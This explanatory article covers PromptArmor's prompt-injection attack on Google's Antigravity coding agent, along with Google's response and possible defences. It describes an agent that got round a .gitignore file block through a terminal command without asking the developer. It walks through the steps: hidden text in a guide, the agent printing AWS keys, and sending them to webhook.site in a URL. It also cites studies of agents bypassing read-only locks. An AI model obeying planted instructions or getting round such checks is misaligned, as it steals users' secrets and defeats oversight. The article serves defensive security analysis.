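# PromptArmor's demonstration of credential theft from Google's Antigravity coding tool

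## What is Antigravity, and why can a web page give it orders?

Google Antigravity is a code editor with an AI agent that can plan work, edit files, run commands and browse the web by itself. On 25 November 2025, a week after the tool's release, the security firm PromptArmor published *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, which showed that hidden text on a web page could make this agent read a developer's cloud credentials and send them, with private code, to an attacker. The report reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. PromptArmor's researchers had accepted the settings that Google recommends during set-up. TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google’s Antigravity into stealing your secrets* (2025) pointed out that the attack relied on the same abilities that Google was promoting as the product's main strength.

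### The editor and its agents

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, the same day as Gemini 3 Pro, the language model it mainly runs on. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, at first took it for one more imitation of Cursor, an existing AI editor, and on a closer look found it more interesting than that. Like Cursor, it is a modified version of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used editor. The public preview cost individuals nothing, ran on Windows, macOS and Linux, and let users swap Gemini for models from Anthropic or OpenAI. (Google has since made Antigravity the name of a family of products, and the original editor is now called Antigravity IDE.)

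Antigravity stood out for how much of the computer its agent could use. In an example from Google's announcement (2025), the agent writes the code for a new feature in a web application, starts the application from the terminal (the window in which a developer types commands to the operating system), then opens it in a browser to check that the feature works. The agent can do all of this without the developer present.

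For browser work, the main agent starts a second one, the browser subagent, which can open pages, click and scroll. The user has to turn on the browser tools first. Google's documentation page *Allowlist / Denylist* describes two checks on where the subagent may go. Google keeps a list of dangerous sites on its own servers and blocks those outright. The user's computer holds an allowlist of web addresses that the subagent may open without asking. For any other address, the browser stops and prompts the user. New users can fill the allowlist with default addresses during set-up.

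Antigravity also has a screen called the Agent Manager, where a developer can start several agents on different tasks and check on them later. Google suggested it for bug fixes and long maintenance jobs that run in the background. The agents produce "artifacts" such as task lists, plans, screenshots and recordings, which the developer can check instead of scrolling through every action. A developer who relies on artifacts therefore sees only a selection of the agent's work, and the agent itself has written much of that selection. The normal conversation view also hides the subagent's steps until the user expands a side panel, according to Google's *Browser Subagent View*. PromptArmor concluded that most agents running at any given moment would have nobody watching them.

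### The settings at first launch

When a user first opened Antigravity, a set-up screen offered four modes: agent-driven, agent-assisted, review-driven and custom. The first three are presets that combine two policies. The terminal auto-execution policy controls whether the agent may run commands without the user's approval, and the review policy controls whether the agent must stop and show its plans. A Coding Blocks tutorial from the launch period lists three options for each policy.

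| Policy | Strictest | Recommended | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal auto-execution | Off: the agent runs no command unasked, except those the user has listed as allowed | Auto: the agent decides, command by command, whether to ask | Turbo: the agent runs every command unasked, except those the user has listed as forbidden |
| Review | Request Review: the agent always stops for approval | Agent Decides: the agent stops when it judges a review necessary | Always Proceed: the agent never stops for approval |

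Google marked agent-assisted development, which uses the two middle options, as the recommended mode. A Google article that the security firm Mindgard quotes in Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) calls it "a good balance", because the agent can make a decision and come back to the user for approval. (By 2026 a set-up guide, Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, was telling newcomers to choose review-driven development.)

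Under the middle options, the model that has just read a stranger's web page also judges whether its next command is safe enough to run without asking. If the page has misled the model about what the task requires, that judgement will rest on the same mistake. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Johann Rehberger, who had earlier reported flaws in Windsurf, the editor from which Antigravity descends, compared this arrangement to rolling dice. He found that Gemini 3 and Claude often refused commands that looked plainly malicious, but that with some effort he could get both to run them. He therefore treats a model's refusals as suggestions rather than a security boundary.

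Developers commonly keep a project's passwords and access keys in a text file named .env. They list that file in .gitignore so that the version-control program Git leaves it out. By default, Antigravity also uses this list to block its agent's file-reading tool from opening the files on it, including .env.

Google warned new users about the risk of exfiltration, which means sending private data out of a system to someone who should not have it. *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (Çelebi, 2025) quotes the terms of use, which acknowledged "certain security limitations", including data exfiltration and unauthorised code execution. Whenever a user opened a new folder of code, another dialog warned that the files' content could lead the agent into unsafe actions. Mindgard found that the agent never finished loading if the user declined to trust the folder,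 which left users little choice. As of 2026, Google's terms make the user "solely responsible" for what an agent does and for the access it gets.

The warnings correctly named the outcome that PromptArmor later produced. To act on them, a developer would have had to read every action or keep secrets off the machine, but the recommended settings and the Agent Manager both encouraged the opposite. PromptArmor called it "extremely implausible" that users would do either consistently, and TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* made much the same criticism.

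### Why text on a page can act as a command

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. When a developer asks Antigravity to follow an online guide, the software combines Google's standing instructions, the developer's request and the text of the guide into one long sequence. The model continues that sequence, and when its output includes a call to a tool such as the terminal or the browser, the software carries out the call.

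The developer's sentence and the stranger's sentence reach the model in the same form, with nothing that reliably marks which one has authority. The training that makes the model useful has also taught it to act on instructions in ordinary language. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from, because all the text is joined into one sequence. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content an AI system will read, so that the system follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker only has to write a web page, and needs no access to the victim's computer or account.

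David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as material to assess, but the model may treat that line as an order. Such a line is easy to hide because software extracts tiny or invisible lettering as ordinary text, even though a human reader would not notice it.

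Coding makes the confusion worse, because a developer who gives an agent an integration guide wants it to follow the instructions on the page, such as installing a package, changing a file or running a test. TechTalks notes that developers often do this with frameworks they don't know, leaving the AI to figure out the rest. An agent that refused all instructions from web pages couldn't do the task. It has to distinguish the guide's proper steps from an attacker's additions, even though both are written as steps in a guide.

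Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the intended command and start a new one, which the database then runs. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

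Language models have no such blank. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C writes that a database engine handles commands and data differently, which gives engineers a distinction to enforce, whereas inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put labels around outside text, train models to rank some instructions above others, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but the labels are tokens too, and an attacker can keep rewording a malicious request. Some products promise to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security.

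One commenter in the Hacker News discussion of PromptArmor's report disputed that the weakness is permanent. The commenter argued that mixing code with data lies behind most classic security flaws, that engineers learned to contain those, and that they would in time do the same for language models. David C's point about databases is a fair reply, though it does not prove that no future design could separate code from data. He says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He advises thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an established term, "confused deputy", which means a program tricked into using its broad privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. If the confusion cannot be removed, the remaining defense is to limit what the model can do.

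### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb for setting that limit predate Antigravity's release. In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that has all three can be tricked into fetching the data and sending it to the attacker, and removing any one of them prevents the theft.

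Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October and which credits Willison's idea, turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

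"Changing state" means altering something, such as deleting a file or making a payment, so Meta's rule covers sabotage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties for a task may still do it, but only under supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta adds that meeting the rule does not make an agent safe, since a person may approve a request without reading it.

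Antigravity with its recommended settings had all three properties on Meta's list. It read web pages, documentation and code that strangers had written. It had access to the developer's private source code, whether or not the .gitignore rule kept it from reading the .env file. It could edit files and run terminal commands, either of which changes state. It could also send data out by opening a web page, because a web address can carry data in its text and whoever runs the site can record every address that visitors request. One reader on Hacker News objected that the agent had only two of the three properties, then withdrew the objection on seeing that the third includes external communication. PromptArmor also reported three other ways to leak data that worked without the optional browser tools.

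That leaves supervision. Under Auto and Agent Decides, the validation came from the model's own judgement, which a prompt injection corrupts, so it is hard to see how it could count as reliable in Meta's sense. A user could choose review-driven development instead, but several programmers in the Hacker News thread thought an agent that asks about every step was hardly worth having.

Meta's list of examples includes a coding agent that works on internal systems and can change them with few human interruptions, so Meta removes the untrusted input by filtering what the agent reads according to who wrote it. Antigravity's users, by contrast, wanted an agent that could look things up on the open web. They also wanted it to run code. Replying to a commenter who would have denied agents the terminal altogether, Willison explained that vendors allow it because an agent that can run the code it writes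 can find out whether it works, which makes the agent far more useful. But the agent can also write code that does anything, including opening a file that its file-reading tool has just refused to open.

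## How did the attack get credentials out of the editor?

In its demonstration, PromptArmor played both the developer and the attacker. The developer wants to connect an application to new AI agents in Oracle's business software, finds an implementation guide on a site called the Oracle Appreciators Blog, and gives Antigravity the guide's address and asks for help. By the end of the task, the attacker has the developer's keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform, along with pieces of private code.

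### From the guide to the attacker's log

Halfway down the guide, in one-point type too small for a person to notice, PromptArmor described a fictitious tool that would help the developer visualise the codebase. To use it, the agent had to summarise the project, pick out a few pieces of code, put all this into a web address and have the browser subagent open that address. PromptArmor also wrote that the tool needed the AWS keys to store the finished picture.

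A real integration guide might contain steps much like these, since setting up a cloud service often involves providing a key. Gemini's recorded reasoning shows it planning the tool call as if it were part of the Oracle task. Gemini should have distinguished the guide's legitimate steps from the attacker's additions, but it failed because the additions were disguised as setup instructions.

Gemini then began to collect the data. It could read the project's source code freely. Antigravity restricts the agent's access to files outside the open project, according to Google's *Agent Modes / Settings*, but the code and the .env file, which held the AWS keys, were both inside it. The file-reading tool blocked Gemini's attempt to open the .env file because it was on the developer's .gitignore list. Gemini then ran an ordinary terminal command that prints a file's contents, and the keys appeared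 in the output.

The .gitignore rule applied only to the file-reading tool. Terminal commands go to the operating system, which doesn't enforce Antigravity's settings and lets the developer's programs open the developer's files. Other coding agents can also read files by either route. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, warns that a control on one route "does not automatically cover the other". A rule that covered both would have protected only the keys, because Antigravity was allowed to read the source code.

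The next control was the terminal auto-execution policy. Its recommended setting left approval to the agent, so Gemini, which was already following the hidden passage, approved its own command. The attack probably raised few warning signs, because it used nothing like the plainly malicious commands that Gemini 3 had often refused in Embrace The Red's tests. Gemini printed a text file, then ran a short Python script to convert the code and keys into characters that a web address can hold, both of which are routine tasks for developers. The harm came from where the output went next, which an agent can easily miss if it evaluates each command separately.

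The address that Gemini built belonged to webhook.site, a public service where anyone can create a web address and see every request made to it. The service is useful for checking what a program sends over the internet, but it also lets an attacker read any data contained in the address. Gemini told the browser subagent to open the address, and the keys and code appeared in the attacker's log without the subagent having to fill in a form or upload a file.

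Antigravity's two checks on web addresses both let the browser open webhook.site. According to Google, its own list of dangerous sites overrides the user's allowlist, so webhook.site, a legitimate service, cannot have been on that list. The allowlist should then have made the browser ask the user first, but Antigravity's default allowlist included webhook.site. PromptArmor does not explain why, though perhaps someone at Google added it because developers find it useful for testing. An allowlist approves a whole site, and any visitor to webhook.site can set up a private inbox to collect other people's data.

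A better allowlist might not have prevented the theft. Willison wondered whether the attack could have worked through a terminal program that fetches web pages. The allowlist governs the browser, and the agent had already used the terminal to get around another restriction, so it could plausibly have done the same with the allowlist.

That left the developer to stop the attack, but the recommended settings did not require them to see a plan, and they might well have left the agent working in the background. A developer who was watching would have had to realise that the visualisation tool was fake and stop the agent before the page opened, because the keys would have been gone after that.

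### Did the model override a safeguard?

PromptArmor captured the reasoning that Gemini produced when it could not open the .env file. Gemini wrote that its first attempts had "hit a dead end due to gitignore restrictions" and that a terminal command might work because it ran at a different level. The condensed version of the hidden passage that Willison published names the .env file but gives no method for getting round the block, so Gemini seems to have devised the workaround itself to achieve the attacker's goal.

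PromptArmor says that Gemini "bypasses its own setting". That wording is reasonable, because the model met a restriction, correctly identified its source, and looked for another route without asking the developer. TechTalks similarly says the agent was smart enough to find a new way into a blocked file but "not wise enough" to question its instructions. Safeguards that rely on a model's cooperation are weak if the model treats every refusal as a technical problem to work around.

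The other reading is that Gemini was solving a problem in the ordinary way, and that Google had never enforced the rule. Developers use .gitignore for secrets, but also for downloaded packages and other files that an agent may have good reason to open. When a later version of Antigravity applied the list to terminal commands, a user complained in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)* that normal development tools had stopped working. So the model can't tell from a refusal that mentions .gitignore whether a file is secret. Docker's own agent software uses .gitignore to keep clutter out of the agent's searches, and a separate list for secrets. Its documentation page, *Ignoring files*, warns that even the second list is "not a sandbox", because an agent with a terminal can still print the file.

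A small test in Cursor, a rival editor, suggests that the ambiguity of .gitignore is only part of the explanation. Cursor has a separate file, .cursorignore, for keeping its AI features away from particular files. A user listed a login form there and then asked for a change to the form, as described in *Security/Privacy issue*, a January 2026 post on Cursor's support forum. Five of the six models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, tried to read the file through the terminal. The sixth, Composer 1, wrote an example file instead. However, a direct request to open a protected file was refused. A member of Cursor's staff called the gap a "known limitation", but agreed that ideally the model would not even try. The evidence is thin because the post gives only one result per model, but it does show that this workaround needs no malicious instructions.

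Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, studied a similar situation on a larger scale. They took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one in the role of the user. The agent then needed to edit a file but found it was read-only. The three models tested got around the read-only restriction in 87 to 94% of runs.

A model might treat a read-only error as a fault to fix, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the restriction completely, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it acknowledged "a hard constraint from the project" and then looked for ways around it.

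The test involved changing files rather than reading secrets, and it did not include Gemini, but it gives a way to tell the two readings apart. For two of the three models, getting round the lock was problem-solving that a clear prohibition could stop, but at least some of the time a prohibition did not stop Kimi K3.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found far fewer attempts. He gave three coding agents tasks with a forbidden shortcut nearby, such as an old route into a service that the documentation marked "do not use". A filter outside the agents' control blocked and logged every forbidden request. The agents made such requests in only 5 of 90 steps, and all of them came from one agent. The explicit labels may explain the lower number, although the study was not designed to test that.

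On balance, the second reading fits Gemini's conduct better. Its recorded reasoning treats the block as an obstacle and never mentions whether the developer wanted the file kept private, though this record is text the model generated and may omit part of what led to the choice. That doesn't make the conduct acceptable, since the agent could have asked. But "bypass" wrongly suggests that terminal access to the file was blocked. A developer who saw that the setting for .gitignore access was off would reasonably have assumed that the agent couldn't read the keys, although the setting blocked only one of its tools.

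A clearer prohibition might have helped, but probably less than it did in Lim and Neo's test, where nobody argued against the rule. In PromptArmor's attack, the model would have had both the developer's rule and the attacker's reason for breaking it in its context.

### How much does the demonstration prove?

PromptArmor showed that the attack could work on Antigravity with the setup Google recommended, without weakening any protection. The browser tools had to be on, but this is not much of a restriction because they were one of the product's main attractions. PromptArmor says three other leaks worked without these tools, but it does not describe them, so readers cannot check the claim. Rehberger separately published leaks that did not need the browser subagent, which makes it easier to believe.

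PromptArmor does not say how often the attack works or how many attempts it made. A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so a single success could come from an attack that nearly always works or from one that rarely does. Rehberger reports that Antigravity resists injections better when the model plans and reasons at length, so the success rate may also depend on the mode a developer has chosen.

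*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes 314 test attacks on two other products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with success rates between 41 and 84%. The researchers put the attack instructions in files of coding rules, which an assistant should normally follow, so an attack through a web page might succeed less often.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested attacks through files in a code repository. When the user asked the agent to run a project's tests, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time in OpenAI's Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode, although both used GPT-5.4. In Codex with the same model, the success rate also depended on how the user worded a request to prepare a project's software environment. It was 17.5% when the request was terse and 37.5% when it was vague and full of typing errors. None of these figures can be taken as the success rate in Antigravity.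 An attacker may not need a high rate, since a poisoned guide can stay online until another developer's agent reads it.

PromptArmor reports no real victims. It wrote the malicious page itself and gave the address directly to the agent. A real attacker would first have to get developers to find and trust the page.

People do plant hidden instructions for coding agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found 43 such attacks on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and tried them on five models with simulated tools. The smallest model, gpt-5.6-luna, complied with 8 of the 43. The stronger models resisted by refusing the task or pointing out the injection. The models were newer than the one PromptArmor tested, and the attacks were different, so the results don't indicate how Gemini 3 would have done in November 2025.

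PromptArmor also has a commercial interest, since it sells a service that monitors the AI in other companies' products and advertises it at the end of the report. This is a reason to be cautious about its choice of scenario and its opinion of how carelessly people would use the tool. It matters less for the main facts, because PromptArmor published screenshots of the settings, the refusal, the workaround and the attacker's log. Anyone who had installed Antigravity that week could also check the default allowlist for webhook.site.

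## What did Google say, and does its answer hold up?

PromptArmor never reported the attack to Google. It wrote that "we did not undertake responsible disclosure" (telling a company about a flaw privately and giving it time to fix the flaw before publishing) because Google had already shown it knew about the risk of data leaks. Some readers missed that PromptArmor hadn't reported the attack. One commenter on Hacker News was alarmed that Google was classifying it as a "Known Issue" ineligible for rewards, as if Google had examined and ruled on it. The rulings on record, in which Google called a flaw intended or already known, were about other attacks reported by other researchers.

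### Flaws that came with the code

Some of Antigravity's weaknesses predate it. According to Johann Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's code, and Antigravity is roughly the result. Magid and Kupchik (2026) examined Antigravity for the security firm Lumia in *The Space Race* and found internal names in the program that refer to Cascade, Windsurf's coding agent.

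Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025, well before the deal, and discussed them publicly in August. When Antigravity came out, he checked whether Google had dealt with them, and the short answer was no. His post of 25 November describes five problems:

- Instructions hidden in a source file could make the agent download a stranger's program and run it, under the default terminal setting.
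- Gemini obeyed instructions written in invisible characters, which a person reviewing the code would not see.
- Antigravity never asked for approval before the agent used tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services.
- The agent's URL-reading tool, which fetches web pages without the browser, could carry the contents of a .env file to an attacker, again without approval.
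- The chat window could leak the same file by displaying an image.

The image leak works because the editor has to request an image from its web address before showing it, and the agent can write a secret into that address. Neither this leak nor the one through the URL-reading tool needs the browser subagent or a terminal command. Rehberger says both leaks came from Windsurf and had been known since May.

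Google's engineers may not have known about the flaws when they licensed the code. The May reports went to Windsurf, and Rehberger, as an outsider, could not tell why the flaws were still there. He guesses that Antigravity's launch caught Google's security team off guard. But his findings had been public since August, three months before the launch, so a pre-launch search for known problems in the licensed code should have found them.

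### A week of reports

Researchers began sending Google reports on launch day, 18 November, and Rehberger says Google then started listing the problems on a public page of known issues. New reports of a listed problem earn no reward because Google already knows about it. Within days, a researcher called p1njc70r had reported the image leak. Willison quotes p1njc70r as saying that Google knew about the problem and "flagged my report as intended behavior".

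On 19 November, Mindgard reported that a code project the user had marked as trusted could plant a program that ran whenever Antigravity started, even after a reinstall. Mindgard sent the report to Google's Vulnerability Rewards Program (VRP), which pays outsiders for qualifying security reports. Google confirmed on the 20th that it was investigating. On the 21st it closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", wrote that it already knew about the issue, and linked to the known-issues page. Mindgard objected the same day that the page described a different issue, and Google reopened the report.

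Mindgard had a good case. The page had one entry on data leaks and one on running commands, and neither mentioned a program that survives reinstallation. The entry on commands also asked researchers to report attacks that worked with the terminal auto-execution policy set to Off. Mindgard's attack worked with that setting, but Google had rejected its report.

By 25 November Google had widened the entry on data leaks. The earlier text covered only leaks through Markdown, a formatting language that can display images in a chat window. In the new text, Google referred to "multiple vectors", added tool invocation as an example, and included "or by other means". Google did not tell Mindgard about the change.

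Mindgard, Rehberger and PromptArmor all published on the 25th. Late that day Google told Mindgard that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google initially judged the flaw not severe enough for a reward, though a panel would look again. Publication may have hurried this reply, but the report had been reopened four days earlier. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), the firm's public record of the flaw, gives the dates of discovery, report and publication, but no date for a fix.

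A company should update a list of known issues as it learns more, so the edit was not wrong in itself. But Google also used the list to decide which reports were new. If Google can widen an entry without dating the change, a researcher can't easily show that a finding was missing from the list on the day they reported it.

### Did the page cover PromptArmor's attack?

In the entry on data leaks, as Mindgard reproduces it, Google wrote that the agent is "cautious in accessing sensitive files" but that "there's no enforcement". That caution is only a tendency of the model, which an injection can override. Google's wording fairly describes PromptArmor's demonstration, since the .gitignore rule restricted only the agent's file-reading tool. Google was franker about this with bug hunters than with developers, who saw only a setting that read "Off".

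It is less clear whether the page covers the last step, in which the browser subagent opened the attacker's address. Mindgard quoted a line that puts "the browser-use agent within Antigravity" outside the page's scope, but Willison, on Hacker News, read the page as listing leaks through the browser agent among the known issues.

If Willison is right, a report from PromptArmor would probably have received the same answer as p1njc70r's, and PromptArmor lost little by not sending one. If Mindgard's line means what it appears to mean, Google had not listed leaks through the browser. PromptArmor would then have had something new to report, possibly for a reward, and its reason for not reporting looks weaker.

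Mindgard's version is better evidence than Willison's because it reproduces the line word for word. Willison was summarising, and the passages he quoted do not mention the browser. He may have seen different wording, because Google was editing the page that week. In March 2026 the security researcher ndevtk quoted Google's request for reports of attacks that work with the terminal policy set to Off, so Google had kept at least that line, but the quotation does not mention the browser.

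The attack can also be read as covered by the page without settling the point. The hidden text misled Antigravity's main agent, which then started the browser subagent much as it would use any other tool, and Google's widened entry covers leaks by the main agent through "tool invocation". The attack would have fit much less well under the entry to which Google referred Mindgard on 21 November, which gave Markdown as its only example.

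PromptArmor does not mention the known-issues page. As evidence that Google knew of the risk, it cites the warning users see when they first open Antigravity, which mentions data exfiltration in general terms. The warning shows that Google knew agents could leak data, but not that Google knew its default allowlist contained webhook.site, the public logging service that received the stolen keys. None of the wording that Mindgard or Willison quotes from the known-issues page mentions the allowlist either.

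### An unsolved problem or a list of bugs?

Google has a real defence. It warned users, described the weakness in public within a week of the launch, and introduced the known-issues page as a list of vulnerabilities that it was "working to fix". It also faced a problem that nobody else had solved. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, a Fortune article (Lazzaro, 2025), quotes John Cranney of the training company Secure Code Warrior as saying that "no model provider has yet solved the problem of prompt injection". Fixing one model against one wording would not have solved it either.

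Several programmers on Hacker News thought "vulnerability" was the wrong word. One argued that anyone who gives a model access to secrets, outside text and the internet should expect leaks. Another compared the developer in PromptArmor's demonstration to someone who installs a malicious software package, and said developers are responsible for checking what they use. A third, tired of such reports, asked whether researchers now meant to file one for every model that follows commands in its input.

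The best reply in the thread was that these are "vulnerabilities in software that we build on top of LLMs", not in the models themselves. A model cannot send anything until somebody connects it to a tool that can. The comparison with a malicious package is also weaker than it looks, because a developer can examine a package and pin its version, whereas an agent may read a different page, or act differently on the same page, each time it runs.

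The fact that no vendor has solved prompt injection explains why Gemini followed the page's hidden instructions, but not why it then had so many ways to send data out. Nobody knows how to make Gemini ignore every hidden instruction, and Google could not have promised that in November 2025. But Google's programmers chose which sites to put on the default allowlist, whether the chat window would load an image from any address, and whether the URL-reading tool would ask before contacting a new site. They could change all of these without any advance in AI. Rehberger described the changes needed for a secure default as "relatively simple bug fixes".

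Google's warnings are not enough, because the recommended settings and the Agent Manager encouraged developers not to watch what the agent was doing. PromptArmor complained that many AI companies were relying on a disclaimer "rather than mitigating the core issues". That criticism is too sweeping to apply to Google, which said it was working on fixes, but developers who installed Antigravity that week had only the disclaimer.

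### What Google's own rules treat as a security flaw

The VRP's rules seem at first to exclude PromptArmor's attack. Google launched a separate reward scheme for its AI products in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection among the issues the scheme does not cover. Google reasoned that a reward scheme is the wrong place for problems with what a model writes, and that people should report those through the product itself.

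The same rules do cover attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, with rewards of up to $15,000 for Google's main products and $10,000 for lesser ones. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives one of Google's examples, a prompt injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google excludes injections that merely make a model write something strange, but PromptArmor's attack plainly steals data.

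A different rule stood in the way of reports that repeated a listed leak. Google (2023) had stated in its earlier criteria for AI products that "issues that we already know about are not eligible for reward". This rule is sensible, since otherwise Google would pay for the same discovery many times, but it has no bearing on how serious a flaw is or whether users are safe in the meantime.

"Intended behavior" is a much stronger claim, because it means the software is working as it should. Google could not consistently say that about the image leak while listing the leak as a vulnerability it was working to fix. Perhaps the label was only the closest one available for closing a duplicate. Google's message to Mindgard supports this, because Google gave the reason that it already knew about the issue and did not argue that the behaviour was right.

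Even if Google did regard such leaks as inherent in a useful agent, its rules for similar cases would still have left it with work to do on the product. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a feature. Google wrote that it should often leave such a feature on, but with protections that limit how widely people can exploit it. Those rules are relevant because Google ran its AI rewards under the abuse scheme until 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

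### What Google said and fixed afterwards

Google's public statements were more reassuring than its page for bug hunters. The Mainstream's *Google's Antigravity AI coding platform faces security concerns after launch* (2025) includes the company's comment on Mindgard's findings. Google said that the Antigravity team "takes all security issues seriously" and encouraged outside researchers to report vulnerabilities. It also confirmed that it knew about data leaks and malicious commands through prompt injection.

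In December a spokesperson gave Lazzaro a fuller account. The spokesperson said Google trains Gemini on attacks so that it learns to resist them, and combines this with "policy enforcement", which reviews the agent's planned actions and can allow them, block them or ask the user for clarification. This is a reasonable design, and it doesn't rely on training alone. But the statement was about Gemini in general, and it is hard to reconcile with Antigravity as it was three weeks earlier, when Google itself had written that there was no enforcement on sensitive files. The spokesperson also said that protection depends heavily on the environment in which a model runs, and in this case Google had supplied the environment as well as the model.

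Google's record on later reports is mixed. Magid and Kupchik found that on macOS, Antigravity was running a small web page that other devices on the same network could open, and the page contained the token that proves a user's identity to Google's AI service. Google paid a reward and told Lumia in January 2026 that it had deployed a fix. It left two other issues unpatched because it did not think they crossed a security boundary, a line the software is supposed to stop attackers from crossing. In one, a malicious program already on the computer could take the same kind of token from Antigravity's memory. Google's policy is to disregard attacks that start on the victim's own machine.

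Lumia thinks the memory attack deserves attention anyway, because security software would attribute the intruder's actions to Antigravity. Google's position is still defensible, since a program already running with a user's privileges can do a lot of harm without using Antigravity. That reasoning doesn't apply to the leak PromptArmor found. PromptArmor's attacker started with only a web page and obtained keys from the developer's computer, which crosses a boundary in any ordinary sense of the term.

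According to CyberScoop, Google also patched a flaw, reported by Pillar Security, that combined prompt injection with Antigravity's own tools, so it did not treat every injection as a risk to accept. But in *Faking the Pipeline*, published in June, Odson and Morris (2026) made Antigravity send out a secret key by displaying an image, seven months after Google had told p1njc70r that it knew about that route. Their test assumed a cooperative user, who told the agent to follow a web page's instructions and then approved a harmless-sounding description of the next step, but the editor still fetched an image from an address that contained a secret. They note that vendors have begun to classify such leaks as expected behaviour. For this route at least, "working to fix" had not produced a complete fix by the following summer.

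### What publishing without a report gained and cost

PromptArmor's decision let it warn developers a week after the launch, when many were deciding whether to install Antigravity. Lumia's Magid and Kupchik waited until February 2026 to publish, after Google had fixed the exposed token, so attackers learned nothing useful from them. But until January, people were running the faulty version on shared networks without knowing about the flaw. Google's answer to p1njc70r had also given PromptArmor some reason to expect little from a private report.

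The drawback is that attackers and Google learned the details on the same day. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, avoids this. Willis (2025), writing for the team, describes a trial in which it alerts the public to unfixed bugs early but withholds the technical details until a deadline passes. Rehberger did something similar with Antigravity. He described his five findings without publishing the text of the attacks, and he withheld other problems until Google fixed them, declined to fix them or ran out of time.

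PromptArmor showed every step of the attack and named the site on the allowlist. Publishing these details probably added little danger, because anyone who installed Antigravity could read the default allowlist, and hiding stolen data in a web address is an old trick. Because PromptArmor chose not to report the attack to Google, the public has no dated ruling from Google on it like the one Mindgard obtained.

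PromptArmor's reason for not reporting is sound for prompt injection in general, since Google could have learned little from one more example. It is much weaker for the allowlist entry for webhook.site, which Google had given no sign of knowing about and could have deleted quickly. If PromptArmor had told Google about the entry privately and published a few days later, developers would have had nearly the same warning and Google would have had a chance to remove the entry first.

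## Which defences would have stopped the leak, and does Antigravity have them now?

Removing webhook.site from the default allowlist would have blocked only one way to send data out of the editor. The attacker took both AWS keys and private code, but Antigravity restricted access only to the keys, so a defence that protects the keys can still leave the code exposed.

| Defence | What it would have stopped | What could still leak | Cost to the developer |
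|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist injection | The whole attack, if the model saw through the hidden text | Keys and code, whenever the text fools the model | Little, though a wary model may refuse proper steps in a guide |
| Human approval of every command | Printing the .env file, if the developer noticed | Code, through the browser | Frequent interruptions |
| File rules enforced by the operating system | Reading the keys | Code | Tools in blocked folders stop working |
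| An allowlist without webhook.site | The browser opening the attacker's address unasked | Keys and code, through the terminal or an approved site | More prompts about new sites |
| No outside network access | Sending anything while the agent works | Data sent later by code the agent has written | No online guides or package downloads |
| Test credentials with a spending cap | None of the steps, but the stolen keys are worth less | Code, and whatever the test account holds | A second account to maintain |

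### Resisting the page, or asking the developer

Only training could have stopped the attack before Gemini read any files, but it is hard to rely on because a developer can't know which wording will fool the model. The stronger models resisted the injections that researchers had collected from GitHub, but an attacker can test new wording on a particular model before publishing it. Even if a model resisted an injection 99 times in 100, a poisoned guide read by 500 agents would still yield about five sets of keys.

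Requiring approval for every command would have stopped Gemini from printing the .env file if the developer had read the approval prompt and seen something wrong. But a request to print the file that holds the keys might look like part of the job. In *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, written for the security firm Pillar, Lisichkin (2026) rejects the assumption "that a human will catch something suspicious" once agents take instructions from outside content. That goes too far, since some developers would surely question a command that prints their passwords, but it is more convincing when a developer has already approved dozens of commands that afternoon.

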